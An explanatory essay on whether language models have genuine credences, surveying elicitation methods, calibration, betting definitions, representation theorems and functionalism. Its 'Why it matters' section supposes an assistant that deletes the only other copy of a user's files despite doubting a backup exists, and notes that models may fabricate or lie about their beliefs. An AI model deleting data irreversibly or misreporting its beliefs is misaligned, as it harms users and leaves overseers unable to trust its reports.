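# Whether language models have genuine credences, and how to test for them

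## What a credence is and which numbers in a language model might express one

A credence is a degree of belief. Philosophers write credences as numbers from 0 (certainty that a claim is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Someone who thinks it will probably rain tomorrow, but isn't sure, has a credence in rain between one half and 1. Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce many numbers on the same scale, and engineers often call them the model's "confidence". Whether any of these numbers is a credence is an open question.

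Suppose a researcher wants to know what probability a language model assigns to rain tomorrow in Bergen, a rainy city in Norway. She can get a number from the model in at least four ways. The figures in this example are invented.

| Kind of number | What the researcher does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | Asks how likely rain is and reads the percentage that the model writes | 0.70 |
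| Next-token probability | Asks for a bare yes or no and looks up the probability that the network gives to "yes" as the next word | 0.91 |
| Answer frequency | Asks whether it will rain in 100 fresh conversations, lets the model write a few sentences each time, and counts how often it concludes "yes" | 0.78 |
| Betting-implied probability | Offers a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, at various prices, and finds the highest price at which the model still buys | 0.55 |

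If a person had a settled opinion about the weather, we would expect the four numbers to lie close together, and would attribute any gap to carelessness or a dislike of gambling. We can't assume that a language model has an opinion for the numbers to reflect. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) found that researchers widely use the first three methods of elicitation (procedures for getting a probability or a decision out of a model). They argued that scientists who use these methods mean "confidence" literally. They also concluded that language models plausibly have credences, though this is unproven, and that the methods might fail to track credences even if the models have them.

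### How a model produces the numbers

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and estimates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Training sets the model's parameters, of which there are hundreds of billions in the models Keeling and Street describe. The model predicts the next token in a piece of text from the internet. A loss function then gives it a larger penalty the less probability it assigned to the token that actually came next, and an algorithm shifts the parameters to reduce the penalty. After a vast number of these steps, the model's probabilities come close to matching the patterns in the text. Developers then usually train it further to answer as a helpful assistant, which changes the probabilities again.

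To write, the program picks a token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. Asked who directed *Fight Club*, a model may produce "David" and then "Fincher". The 70% in the table was also sampled this way, so a second run might have given 65% or 80%.

The user can also change the weights of the lottery. Before it has probabilities the network has raw scores, or logits, and the program turns the score x of each token into a probability by the formula

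p = e^(x/T) / (sum of e^(x/T) over all tokens),

where T is a setting by the name of temperature. Take a score of 2.3 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and ignore every other token. At T = 1 the probability of "yes" is 0.91. At T = 0.5 it is 0.99, and at T = 2 it is 0.76. Another common setting, top-p, restricts the lottery to the smallest set of tokens whose joint probability passes a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, "yes" passes by itself at T = 1, and all hundred answers would be "yes". The network is the same throughout; only the user's settings differ. For this reason Keeling and Street suggest that anyone who reads a credence off answer frequencies should use the temperature from training (typically 1) and leave the lottery unrestricted.

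With those settings, the frequency of a one-word answer approaches its next-token probability as the number of trials grows. In the Bergen example, the two numbers differ because the model writes a few sentences before it concludes, and its conclusion depends on which sentences it happened to sample.

### Belief, chance and feeling

Full belief is the attitude of taking something to be true. On the traditional picture, a person can only believe a proposition, disbelieve it or withhold judgement. The philosopher Elizabeth Jackson shows in *The Cognitive Science of Credence* that this leaves out differences in confidence: she believes both that she will go to the gym later today and that the sun will rise tomorrow, but her credence is about 0.8 in the first and about 0.9999 in the second. Philosophers disagree about how belief and credence are related. Some hold that to believe something is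 to have a credence in it above some threshold. Others reduce credence to belief, so that a credence of 0.5 in heads is a full belief that the probability of heads is 0.5. Dualists hold that neither attitude reduces to the other.

The proposal that credences are beliefs about probability matters for language models because a model that writes "the probability of rain is 70%" has produced a sentence about probability. Wolfgang Schwarz rejects the proposal in *Are credences beliefs about probability?*. We can imagine an agent who accepts bets on a claim and professes confidence in it, while judging that the evidence gives it a low probability. The agent may be irrational, but the description makes sense, which it would not if the credence were just the judgement about the evidence. If Schwarz is right, even a sincere and well-founded report that the evidence makes rain 70% likely need not express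 a credence of 0.7.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) separates three concepts of probability: how strongly evidence supports a claim, how confident an agent is, and a physical feature of systems such as radium atoms that doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. Credence is the second and chance is the third. If two people disagree about the chance that a die lands six, at least one of them is mistaken. If one is merely more confident of a six than the other, they have different credences, and each credence is a fact about the person who holds it. Relative frequency, the proportion of sixes in a long run of throws, is objective, like chance.

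In his course text *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Schwarz compares credence with mass: we ascribe a mass of 2 kg to a lump of iron because of how it behaves on a balance. He also gives a good reason not to think of credence as a feeling of conviction that comes in strengths. Rationality requires being certain of logical truths, such as that it will either rain or not rain. If credence were a feeling, people would be required to feel the strongest possible conviction whenever such a sentence crossed their minds, and it is hard to see why anyone should. It is also unclear why a feeling should follow the evidence or guide choices. Rejecting the idea that credence is a feeling removes one obstacle to ascribing credences to language models. Keeling and Street point out that one can consistently ascribe credences to a model and deny that it has any experiences.

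### The rules that credences ought to obey

The usual standard for rational credences is the probability calculus, which Andrei Kolmogorov put into axioms in 1933. Write Cr(A) for an agent's credence in the proposition A. In the form in which *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* states the axioms, they are:

- Cr(A) lies between 0 and 1.
- If A is logically necessary, Cr(A) = 1.
- If A and B cannot both be true, Cr(A or B) = Cr(A) + Cr(B).

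Suppose someone has a credence of 0.3 that Bergen will be dry tomorrow, 0.5 that it will have light rain and 0.2 that it will have heavy rain. Only one of these can happen, so her credence in any rain must be 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. She is certain that one of them will happen, so the three must add up to 1, as they do here. Credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain would break the rules of probability, because the two should sum to 1.

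A conditional credence is a credence in one proposition, A, on the supposition that another, B, is true. If Cr(B) is above 0, then Cr(A | B) = Cr(A and B) / Cr(B). For example, if someone has a credence of 0.7 in rain and 0.2 in heavy rain, her credence in heavy rain given rain is 0.2 / 0.7, or about 0.29. This is the share of her credence in rain that goes to heavy rain.

Bayes' theorem follows from that formula and turns a conditional credence round:

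Cr(A | B) = Cr(B | A) × Cr(A) / Cr(B).

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses the example of a die that is either fair or a trick die with a six on every face, where you give each possibility a credence of 0.5. A trick die is certain to land six and a fair one does so with probability 1/6, so your credence that the next throw will be a six is 1 × 0.5 + 1/6 × 0.5 = 7/12. By Bayes' theorem, your credence in the trick die, supposing that the next throw is a six, should be (1 × 0.5) / (7/12) = 6/7, or about 0.86. Under Bayes' rule for learning, 6/7 should become your new credence in the trick die once you have seen the six and learned nothing else.

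Expected utility connects credence with action. A utility measures how much an agent wants an outcome, and the expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by the agent's credences. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a mushroom that you think is either an edible paddy straw, with credence 0.8, or a deadly death cap, with credence 0.2. Suppose a good meal has utility +1, hunger −1 and death −100. Eating the mushroom then has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−100) = −19.2, while going hungry has −1, and a rational agent chooses the act with the higher expected utility. With these utilities, eating would be worthwhile only if the credence in a death cap were below about 0.02. A choice can therefore reveal something about an agent's credences, provided we already know how much the agent wants each outcome.

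The price in the last row of the Bergen table is based on the same arithmetic. For a buyer who cares only about expected money, the value in pounds of a ticket that pays £1 if it rains equals her credence in rain. A model that buys at 55p and refuses at 56p behaves like such a buyer with a credence of about 0.55. This behaviour does not settle whether the model is such a buyer, or whether bets can define a credence at all.

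### Calibration, coherence and credence

Someone who asks whether a model's probabilities are "any good" may be asking whether they fit the facts, whether they are consistent with each other, or whether they are degrees of belief at all. People discussing language models easily shift between these questions.

Calibration is one way credences can fit the facts. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid 1982) defines it using weather forecasts. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for every other probability. A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing rainy days from dry ones, as a simple case in *Calibeating*, a paper on scoring forecasts, shows. If it rains every second day, a forecaster who correctly alternates between 100% and 0% is perfectly calibrated, but so is one who says 50% every day. The Brier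 score, which averages the squared gap between forecast and outcome, is 0 for the first and 0.25 for the second.

Calibration does not require beliefs either. A forecaster can use "climatology", meaning past averages. Northern Vermont University's *The "Climatology" Technique* gives the example of a record showing rain on 1 summer day in 100 in Los Angeles. A printed table that gave a 1% chance of rain there for every day in July and August would be calibrated as long as the climate held. It would be coherent too if it also gave 99% for no rain. But the table has no beliefs about the weather. Its figure stays at 1% when black clouds come in, and nothing the table does depends on that figure.

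Suppose a man is always 95% sure that he remembers where he parked. He walks straight there without checking and would bet on it, but he is right only six days out of ten. He clearly has credences, even though they are badly calibrated. Credences can also be incoherent, meaning that they violate the probability axioms. Jackson notes that Frank Ramsey and the other early writers who introduced the idea took credences to obey these axioms by definition, whereas many epistemologists now allow that real human credences are fuzzy and sometimes irrational. It would be odd to hold a language model to a stricter standard.

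Meteorologists draw a related distinction. In a 1993 essay summarised by the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, Allan Murphy separated a forecast's *consistency*, its match with the forecaster's own best judgement, from its *quality*, its match with what happened. A forecaster who privately thinks 70% and publishes 90% fails on consistency even if 90% turns out to be the better number. Consistency does not apply to the printed table, because there is no private judgement behind its figure. It is unclear whether a language model's 70% is more like the forecaster's or the table's. The difficulty is that a model could be calibrated "by simply imitating a calibrated individual", as Stephanie Lin and colleagues remarked in 2022 (quoted by Keeling and Street).

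Coherence is not a sufficient test either. Mass and length, suitably scaled, satisfy Kolmogorov's axioms, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, but nobody considers them kinds of probability, because they do not play the right role in our thinking. The formula that produces next-token probabilities guarantees that they are positive and sum to 1, so their coherence over tokens is no evidence of belief. Coherence across questions is better evidence, because the formula does not fix how the probability of "yes" after one question relates to the probability of "no" after its negation. Hofweber, Hase and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, ask whether norms of coherence apply to language models at all. Numbers that do not add up show a failure of rationality only if they express beliefs, which the entries in a misprinted table do not.

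In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein propose accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use as criteria for a belief inside a model, and warn against relying on any one of them alone. The computer scientist Bryan Wilder argues that a system can be perfectly predictable without having beliefs, and that the test is whether treating it as a more or less rational agent makes its behaviour predictable. He also asks what would hold the beliefs. Possible holders include the trained network, the network with a particular set of instructions, and the network together with a whole conversation. If the model gives a probability of 0.70 for rain in one conversation and 0.40 in another, it may be a single incoherent believer, or each conversation may have its own coherent believer.

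### Why it matters

People use a model's stated confidence to decide how far to trust its advice. On questions like those used to check its calibration, if claims that the model makes at 90% come true nine times in ten, a patient or an investor can rely on the number whatever produces it. Calibration is less helpful when the model also acts. Suppose an assistant states a 60% probability that a backup exists and then deletes the only other copy of the files. If the 60% were a credence, we would expect the assistant not to delete the files, but we have no reason to expect that if the number is only the sort of text that careful people write.

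Honesty depends more directly on whether models have beliefs. On the usual definition, lying is asserting what one believes to be false, and many accounts of deception also refer to the deceiver's beliefs. A model without beliefs can be wrong, and its output can mislead people, but it cannot lie in this sense. If a model has beliefs, an investigator needs a way to find out what they are. *Still no lie detector for LLMs* explains that she cannot just ask the model, because models make things up and may even lie. The model's report of a belief is therefore open to the same doubt as the statement she set out to check.

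## Defining credence by bets and preferences

If we define credence as how strongly a system believes something, we need to know what belief is and which systems have it. This matters little for people, since hardly anyone doubts that they have beliefs, but it means the definition can't help us decide whether a language model has credences. A definition based on choices looks more useful, because a researcher can observe what a person or a program chooses without first deciding whether it has a mind.

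Philosophers wanted to define credence in terms of bets and preferences long before there were language models. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, describe a sceptic who doubts that beliefs and desires exist, or that anyone can sensibly put numbers on them. A theorist who could define both in terms of preferences, which show in behaviour, could answer this sceptic. Eriksson and Hájek, in *What are degrees of belief?* (2007), give another reason to want a definition. Many authors argue that credences should obey the probability calculus without settling what credences are, and if the numbers in their arguments are not degrees of belief, the arguments fail to show this. Eriksson and Hájek examine the leading accounts of credence and reject them all.

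### Credence as a betting price

Identifying degrees of belief with betting rates has long been common, as Rabinowicz and Eriksson (2014) remark in *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference*. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti explicitly equated the two. As *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* states the view, an agent has credence x in a proposition if and only if she would buy a unit bet on it for up to £x and sell one for £x or more. A unit bet on rain is the £1 ticket from the Bergen example, whose seller keeps the price and pays the buyer £1 if it rains. Someone with a credence of 0.7 in rain therefore buys at 69p, sells at 71p, and is indifferent at 70p. On this definition, a language model that buys below 55p and sells above it has a credence of 0.55 in rain, regardless of its internal workings or the percentage it writes when asked. De Finetti could also use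 the definition to argue for the probability axioms, because an agent whose prices violate them will accept bets that together guarantee a loss.

Eriksson and Hájek object that people bet, or refuse to bet, for reasons unconnected with what they think will happen. The owner of a football team might, out of loyalty, pay 80p for a ticket that pays £1 if her side wins, though she thinks it has no better than an even chance. De Finetti's definition would give her a credence of 0.8. A puritan who disapproves of gambling won't buy or sell a ticket at any price, so the definition gives him no credence in rain, even if he takes an umbrella because he expects it. A language model trained to be agreeable might take whichever side of a bet the user seems to favour, and one trained not to gamble might decline every ticket. This problem is harder to correct in a model. The owner can tell us about her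 loyalty, and we can check what she says against the rest of her conduct, but we have as much reason to doubt a model's account of its own motives as the price it accepts.

The definition is also circular. To infer a buyer's credence in rain from her purchase of a ticket, we have to assume that she thinks the ticket is genuine and the seller will pay, and these are further credences. A buyer with a credence of 0.7 in rain who gives the seller a 0.8 chance of paying, whether or not it rains, should offer at most 0.7 × 0.8 = 56p. If we define her trust in the seller by another bet, we have to make the same assumptions about that bet. The circularity is a particular problem for a model offered a ticket in a chat window, because the model, if it has credences at all, should probably expect that nobody will pay.

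A different objection is that if credence is defined by bets, it can't explain them. We say that a woman bet on the Broncos because she was confident they would win. If her confidence is just her readiness to bet, we have said only that she bet because she was ready to. Frank Ramsey took the strength of a belief to be a cause of action, and called it "a causal property" of the belief in a passage quoted in *Betting against the Zen Monk* (Elliott 2019). The objection is equally strong for language models. A researcher who wants to know why a model stops buying at 55p learns nothing from hearing that its credence is 0.55 if that is only another name for the price.

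Measuring credence with money causes a further problem, because most people value an extra pound less the more they have. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* has an exercise about someone who owns £1, gives rain a credence of one half, and assigns a utility of log(n) to owning £n. She should refuse to pay 40p for a bet that pays £1 if it rains, even though the expected payoff is 50p. Buying the bet would leave her with £1.60 or £0.60, for an average utility of about (0.47 − 0.51) / 2 = −0.02, while keeping her pound has a utility of log(1) = 0. Her break-even prices are about 38p for buying the bet and 62p for selling it. No single price satisfies de Finetti's definition, so under that definition she has no credence in rain, even though the example stipulates that it is one half.

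For people, the easy remedy is to keep the stakes small relative to their wealth. If the bettor owned £1,000, each price would differ from 50p by little more than a hundredth of a penny. A language model has no wealth from which to calculate such a correction. An experimenter can tell it that it owns £1,000, but she can't assume it will then value money as a person with £1,000 would.

Finally, betting on a proposition can affect whether it is true. The textbook's author is quite confident that he will buy no bets today, but he would be foolish to pay even 10p for a bet on that proposition, since the purchase would make it false. Eriksson and Rabinowicz (2013), in *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief*, trace such cases to a difference between someone's credence in a proposition and her credence that it would be true if she bet on it. The price she would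 pay for the bet reflects the second credence. The two credences agree when ordinary people bet on the weather, so one could restrict the definition to propositions that betting doesn't affect.

That restriction helps less with a language model, because the offer of a bet is part of the text from which the model works out its next words. A user who asks 90p for a ticket on rain gives the model a hint that rain is likely. People take hints too, but a person has an opinion about the weather before the offer arrives, and it isn't obvious that a model has one until someone prompts it. A model is easier to test in one respect, because a researcher can offer each price in a fresh conversation so that no offer influences the next.

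### Bets as a measuring instrument

The American philosopher Richard Jeffrey made a weaker claim than de Finetti. Jackson lists him with Ramsey among those who held that betting behaviour measures credence but is not the same thing. A thermometer in full sun gives the wrong air temperature, but the air still has a temperature and thermometers are still useful. Similarly, the owner's 80p is a bad measurement of credence, and the puritan's refusal provides no measurement at all. Jackson's own position is close to this one. She suggests that betting behaviour might be a useful but imperfect guide to someone's credences.

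This is a sensible reply to the counterexamples, but accepting it means giving up the definition. If a price can be a wrong reading, it must be a reading of something else, which the measuring view doesn't specify. With people, we can rely on ordinary understanding. We know that the owner's price is misleading because we know about loyalty and because she sounds gloomy when she talks about the team. But we don't already know the credences of any language model, so we have no model on which to check the instrument. If the model in Bergen pays 55p and writes 70%, either number may be wrong, or there may be no credence to measure.

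### Why choices fix belief and desire only jointly

Most of these cases arise because we can infer someone's credence from a choice only if we know how much she wants each outcome, a difficulty the mushroom example already raised. The three people in this invented example make the same bets but have different credences.

| | Credence in rain | Utility of £1 if it rains | Utility of £1 if it stays dry | Highest price for a unit bet on rain |
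|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0.60 | 1 | 1 | 60p |
| Ben | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 | 60p |
| Cleo | 0.43 (exactly 3/7) | 2 | 1 | 60p |

Ben likes to spend his money at an outdoor market, so a pound is worth half as much to him in the rain. Cleo takes taxis when it rains, so a pound is worth twice as much to her then. A buyer at 60p gains 40p if it rains and loses 60p if it doesn't. Ben's credence in rain is 0.75, so his expected utility from the purchase is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.25 × 1 × 0.6 = 0. Cleo's credence is 3/7, so hers is 3/7 × 2 × 0.4 − 4/7 × 1 × 0.6, which is also 0. All three therefore break even at 60p.

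Offering more bets on the weather won't reveal how Ada, Ben and Cleo differ. For Ada, any bet that pays r pounds if it rains and d pounds if it stays dry, with losses counted as negative, has an expected utility of 0.6r + 0.4d. For Ben it is 0.375r + 0.25d, which is 5/8 of Ada's figure, and for Cleo it is 10/7 of Ada's figure. So all three accept and refuse the same bets on the weather, at any stakes and on either side, although Ben is fairly confident of rain and Cleo thinks it less likely than not.

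We could tell which was which by asking them why they want money or by following Cleo to the taxi rank. We lack this sort of background knowledge about a language model. To conclude from a price of 60p that a model has a credence of 0.6, we have to assume that it values a pound equally in both cases, and it is doubtful that it values pounds at all. Of all the objections to the betting interpretation, this one worsens the most when we move from people to models, so some experimenters look for tests that assume no particular utility.

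### Ramsey's method and the representation theorems

In a 1926 essay, Ramsey showed how to derive both an agent's beliefs and her desires from her preferences, given certain assumptions. His method starts with a proposition whose truth she doesn't care about for its own sake, such as that a certain coin lands heads. Suppose she prefers a dinner out to nothing, but is indifferent between a gamble that gives her dinner on heads and nothing on tails and one that does the reverse. Then her credence in heads must be one half, because if she thought heads more likely, she would prefer the first gamble.

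The coin then serves to measure how much she wants other things. Give nothing a utility of 0 and dinner a utility of 1. If she would as soon have a film ticket for certain as a gamble on the coin between dinner and nothing, the film has a utility of 0.5. If she would as soon have a theatre ticket as a gamble on the coin between the film and dinner, the theatre is at 0.75, and so on up and down the scale. Now offer her dinner if it rains and nothing otherwise. If she values this exactly as much as the theatre ticket, her credence in rain is 0.75. In general,

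Cr(A) = (U(bet on A) − U(losing prize)) / (U(winning prize) − U(losing prize)).

This method doesn't use money, so it avoids the problem of money's declining value. But it still requires that dinner be worth as much on a rainy evening as on a dry one. Otherwise, the problem in the case of Ben and Cleo arises again.

The American statistician Leonard Savage generalised the approach in 1954. He considered preferences among acts, each of which fixes an outcome for every possible state of the world. He required these preferences to meet several constraints, including transitivity, which means that someone who prefers a to b and b to c must prefer a to c. If an agent's preferences meet all the constraints, exactly one probability function can be paired with a utility function so that she always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. The utility function is also unique, except for the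 choice of a zero and a unit, as with temperature scales. A result of this kind is called a representation theorem, and it can look like a complete solution to the problem of joint determination.

The uniqueness of the representation depends heavily on the assumptions. Standard theorems use only utilities that stay the same from state to state, so Savage's would assign Ben and Cleo the same 0.6 as Ada. Meacham and Weisberg note that such theorems can't correctly represent people for whom the value of an outcome varies with the state, as it arguably does for most of us. Savage's theorem also counts every assignment of outcomes to states as an act and requires the agent to have preferences about all of them, including one that gives her a dry walk home in a state where it pours all evening. Elliott quotes the decision theorist James Joyce, who finds mostly "smoke and mirrors" in how these theories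 secure unique representations.

None of this applies to a language model unless it also has preferences and they form a single ordering. Choices collected across many separate conversations may not form one, particularly if the preferences belong to each conversation rather than to the trained network.

### Zynda's rival description

Even an agent who satisfies every constraint leaves room for a different account of what is in her head. Lyle Zynda made the point in 2000 with a simple construction. Take the probability function p from a representation theorem and define a new function,

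b(A) = 9 × p(A) + 1,

which runs from 1 to 10. If p gives rain 0.7 and no rain 0.3, b gives them 7.3 and 3.7. These add up to 11, although b gives a certainty only 10, so b is not additive and is not a probability function. Now suppose that the agent has b as her degrees of belief and follows a different rule of choice. Where expected utility theory multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability, she multiplies it by b − 1, and picks the act with the highest total. Since b − 1 is just 9p, each total is nine times the expected utility, and she ranks all acts exactly as before. Her preferences fit both descriptions perfectly.

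The objection that b is only p in other units, as Fahrenheit is to Celsius, has some merit, because the choice of the numbers 0 and 1 is a convention. But the trick also works with functions that differ from p in more than their end points. If b is p squared, an agent who weights outcomes by the square root of b will still choose just like an expected utility maximiser. A credence of 0.8 is twice as strong as one of 0.4 on the scale of p, but four times as strong on the scale of p squared, where the values are 0.64 and 0.16. If it is a real fact about someone that she is twice as confident of one thing as of another, at most one of these descriptions is correct, and her preferences don't reveal which.

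I don't expect this problem to be any worse for a language model. It may even be a little easier, because an investigator can examine the network's internals for the quantity its computations use, which might be a probability, a score on some other scale, or neither.

### From a good description to a state of mind

Meacham and Weisberg argue that being able to represent an agent as having certain credences and utilities doesn't show that she has them. A cash machine can be represented as a human teller with a tireless work ethic, but this gives us no reason to think that it is one. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes is struck on the head and acquires all the credences and utilities of his enemy Moriarty, while his preferences stay the same. He now wants Irene Adler to be in danger and is confident that a certain plan will endanger her, yet he prefers the plan that keeps her safe. Because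 his preferences haven't changed, a representation theorem still assigns him the probabilities and utilities he had before the blow, although he no longer has them.

Ruling out cases like this requires an assumption that links the function in the theorem to the agent's real degrees of belief. Meacham and Weisberg argue that no such assumption works. If it is an empirical claim about people, the evidence is against it. People who know that cockroaches are harmless leave the room rather than brush one off the desk. Many will drive across town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill, but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer. Psychologists have found that people reliably violate the theorems' constraints, including transitivity.

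A defender might claim only that expected utility theory is approximately true of us. Meacham and Weisberg answer that other theories, such as Kahneman and Tversky's cumulative prospect theory, approximate human choices better. The defender might instead say that the theorem would describe our credences if our preferences met the constraints, but nobody has evidence about creatures so unlike us. Or she might stipulate that "degree of belief" means whatever number the theorem delivers. Most people would then have no degrees of belief, because they violate the constraints. Those who had them would maximise expected utility by definition, so it would make no sense to advise them to do it. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, agrees that the theorems give no indication that the constructed probabilities match anyone's degrees of belief. He prefers to start from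 the aim of having accurate beliefs and derive norms for preference from that.

The evidence from psychology is about humans, and a language model could satisfy the constraints better than we do. The cash machine case raises a more serious problem. When we fit a probability function to a person's choices, we assume that she has opinions and try only to measure how confident she is. Whether a language model has opinions is itself in question, so even a perfect fit between its bets and a credence of 0.55 would not show that it was any different from the cash machine.

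### Elliott's defence and the Zen monk

Edward Elliott thinks that the critics have mostly attacked positions that few people held. Ramsey took beliefs to be causes of preferences and, in suitable circumstances, used preferences to measure how strong the beliefs were. Savage called his account highly idealised and accepted that ordinary people have partial beliefs even though they violate its axioms. Elliott adds that nearly all the rivals of expected utility theory keep its basic structure and add something, such as an attitude to risk. He concludes that Ramsey's formula gets something fundamentally right, even if it is not exactly true of anyone. The formula also helps to explain why credences have numbers, because the value of a bet lies between the values of its two prizes and the strength of the belief determines where in that range it falls.

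Elliott's main target is an example from Eriksson and Hájek. A Zen monk looks across a valley at a mountain he believes is Everest and not K2. He is indifferent among all things, so he doesn't prefer to take or refuse any bet. Eriksson and Hájek argue that if such a monk is possible, no account can tie credence to preference by definition. Elliott grants that the monk refutes the view that present preferences settle a person's credences. Two such monks, Zee and Zed, could have different credences and the same total lack of preferences, and new evidence wouldn't make their preferences differ, because neither would care what it showed.

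But we can still ask what Zee and Zed would choose if they came to want something while their credences stayed the same. Elliott illustrates the idea with a robot that has one compartment for beliefs and another for desires. Investigators hold the belief compartment fixed, try every setting of the desire compartment, and record the resulting preferences. They then look for the credences that would produce all of those preferences. For any two different credence functions, some desires would lead to different preferences. For example, suppose the robot values dinner at 1, a film at 0.7 and nothing at 0, and is offered either the film or a gamble that yields dinner if it rains and nothing otherwise. It will be indifferent if its credence in rain is 0.7, but will prefer the film if its credence is 0.4.

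The monk example matters for language models because a network that only predicts text might be well informed about the world and want nothing. On de Finetti's definition, such a network would have no credences, but if the monk is possible, wanting nothing doesn't rule them out. Elliott's robot also suggests an experiment in which a model is given a series of goals in its instructions, to see whether a single set of credences explains its choices under all of them. However, Elliott designed the robot with separate compartments for beliefs and goals, and expects even human brains to fit that design at best approximately. In a real network, the instruction that changes the goal may also change whatever functions as belief.

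### Degree of belief as a primitive concept

Eriksson and Hájek propose that we stop trying to define degree of belief in terms of other concepts and treat it as a primitive that forms the basis of our best theory of rational belief and decision. Bets could still be evidence of what someone believes, as Jeffrey thought, but they would have no special status. The cases of the owner, the puritan and the monk would then no longer be puzzling.

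A primitivist still has to explain why someone's credence in rain should be 0.2 rather than 0.3. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes one answer, which de Finetti also explored. It begins with comparisons, such as being more confident that Bob is German than that he is French. Anyone with that opinion should also be more confident that he is German or Russian than that he is French or Russian. If all of an agent's comparisons meet this condition and five others, exactly one probability function ranks the propositions as she does. This approach doesn't use utilities, so it doesn't need to separate belief from desire. But the sixth condition is so complicated that many philosophers hesitate to demand it even of rational people, and on this approach an agent who violates it has no numerical credences.

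Primitivism allows that a language model with no preferences might have credences, but it doesn't help us decide whether a particular model does. We learn to apply the concept to other people by living among them and noticing what they expect, and it is hard to say how much of that carries over to a chatbot. Jackson notes that Hájek himself no longer holds primitivism. Meacham and Weisberg, who also reject defining credence by preferences, favour treating it as a theoretical notion that grew out of everyday talk of confidence. On their view, it will take serious empirical work to say what credences are and how they behave, or even to be sure that the notion is viable.

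## Identifying credence by its role between evidence, chance and action

Functionalists about the mind identify a credence by its functional role, which is its whole pattern of causes and effects. They say that a credence is whatever state has that role. We can identify mass in the same way. A heavy lump of iron pushes down harder on a balance than a light one does, stretches a spring further, and takes a harder push to get moving. Any one of these signs can mislead, for example if there is a magnet under the balance, but we can still define mass as the property responsible for all of these effects.

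Functionalism avoids the main problem with the betting definition, because a functionalist can weigh the 80p that the football team's owner pays out of loyalty against everything else she says and does. Unlike primitivism, it also gives us something to look for in a language model.

### The method

David Lewis (1972) explained the method with a murder mystery in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*. A detective tells the guests at a country house that X, Y and Z conspired to kill Mr Body, that Y set a time bomb in the attic, that X gave Z a lead pipe in the billiard room, and so on. The detective doesn't explain the names "X", "Y" and "Z", but the guests understand every other word, so they know that X is whoever did what the detective says X did. If they find out that Plum, Peacock and Mustard did all these things, and that no other three people did, they can deduce, without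 any further hypothesis, that X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard.

The same procedure works for credence:

1. Collect the generalisations about credence that everyone accepts. For example, people who see black clouds usually become more confident of rain, and people who are confident of rain and want to stay dry usually take an umbrella.
2. Join them into one long sentence and replace each mental term with a variable: "There are states C and D such that seeing black clouds usually strengthens C towards rain, and C towards rain together with D towards staying dry usually leads to taking an umbrella, and so on." Philosophers call this a Ramsey sentence.
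3. Look for states of the person, animal or machine that make the sentence true.
4. If exactly one set of states does so, or comes closer than any other and close enough, those states are its credences and desires.

Lewis wanted to use only platitudes, statements that everyone knows and knows that everyone else knows, because he thought words for mental states get their meaning from them. The exact rules in the next part are a theorist's more precise version of these platitudes, since few people have heard of conditional probability.

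The procedure does not require neurons. Lewis allowed that different neural "(or other)" states might occupy the same role in different organisms, so a pattern of activity in a computer is also a candidate. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes a prominent research strategy of this general kind, which searches language models for internal representations that could constitute beliefs, desires and intentions.

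### Evidence, chance and choice

The rule for evidence is the one that took the credence in the trick die from 1/2 to 6/7. If E is everything an agent has just learned, her new credence in A should equal her old credence in A on the supposition of E:

Cr_new(A) = Cr_old(A | E).

A language model has to meet this condition within a conversation, because its weights are frozen once people are using it (Goldstein and Levinstein 2026, *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*). We also have to specify E carefully. If a user writes that black clouds are coming in over Bergen, the model has learned that someone wrote this, which is weaker evidence of rain than the clouds would be.

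The rule for chance comes from Lewis, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980), who named it the Principal Principle. If Cr is a reasonable initial credence function, meaning the opinions someone could reasonably start with before having any evidence, then

Cr(A | the chance of A is x, and E) = x,

for any admissible E that is compatible with the chance being x. The principle concerns the chance that an agent supposes there to be. A coin's actually being fair has no bearing on the credence of someone who thinks it is biased.

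Suppose someone is going to toss a coin at noon, and you are sure that its chance of heads is 50%. Your credence in heads should then be 50%. Now suppose you also know that the coin's centre of mass is off to one side and that it fell heads in 86 of its last 100 tosses. You may well be unreasonable to remain sure that the chance is 50%. But if you do remain sure, your credence in heads should stay at 50%, because this evidence is "admissible", meaning that it bears on the outcome of the toss only by bearing on the chance of heads.

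In the afternoon, a fairly reliable witness tells you that the coin fell heads. You are still sure that the chance just before noon was 50%, but your credence in heads should now be much higher. If the witness is right nine times out of ten, whichever way the coin fell, Bayes' theorem makes it (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9. The witness's report is inadmissible. Loewer counts information about A as inadmissible if it goes beyond information about A's chance. If the principle were not restricted to admissible evidence, it would contradict the probability axioms. In the simplest case, which Schwarz gives in *Can evidence be inadmissible?*, E includes the information that A is false, so the credence in A has to be 0 whatever the chance was.

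This matters when researchers test language models, because a model's training data may include the outcome. If we tell a model that a past election result had a 30% chance on the morning of the vote, and it gives that result a probability of 98%, its answer may be based on reports of who won. A fair test needs outcomes that can't be in the training data.

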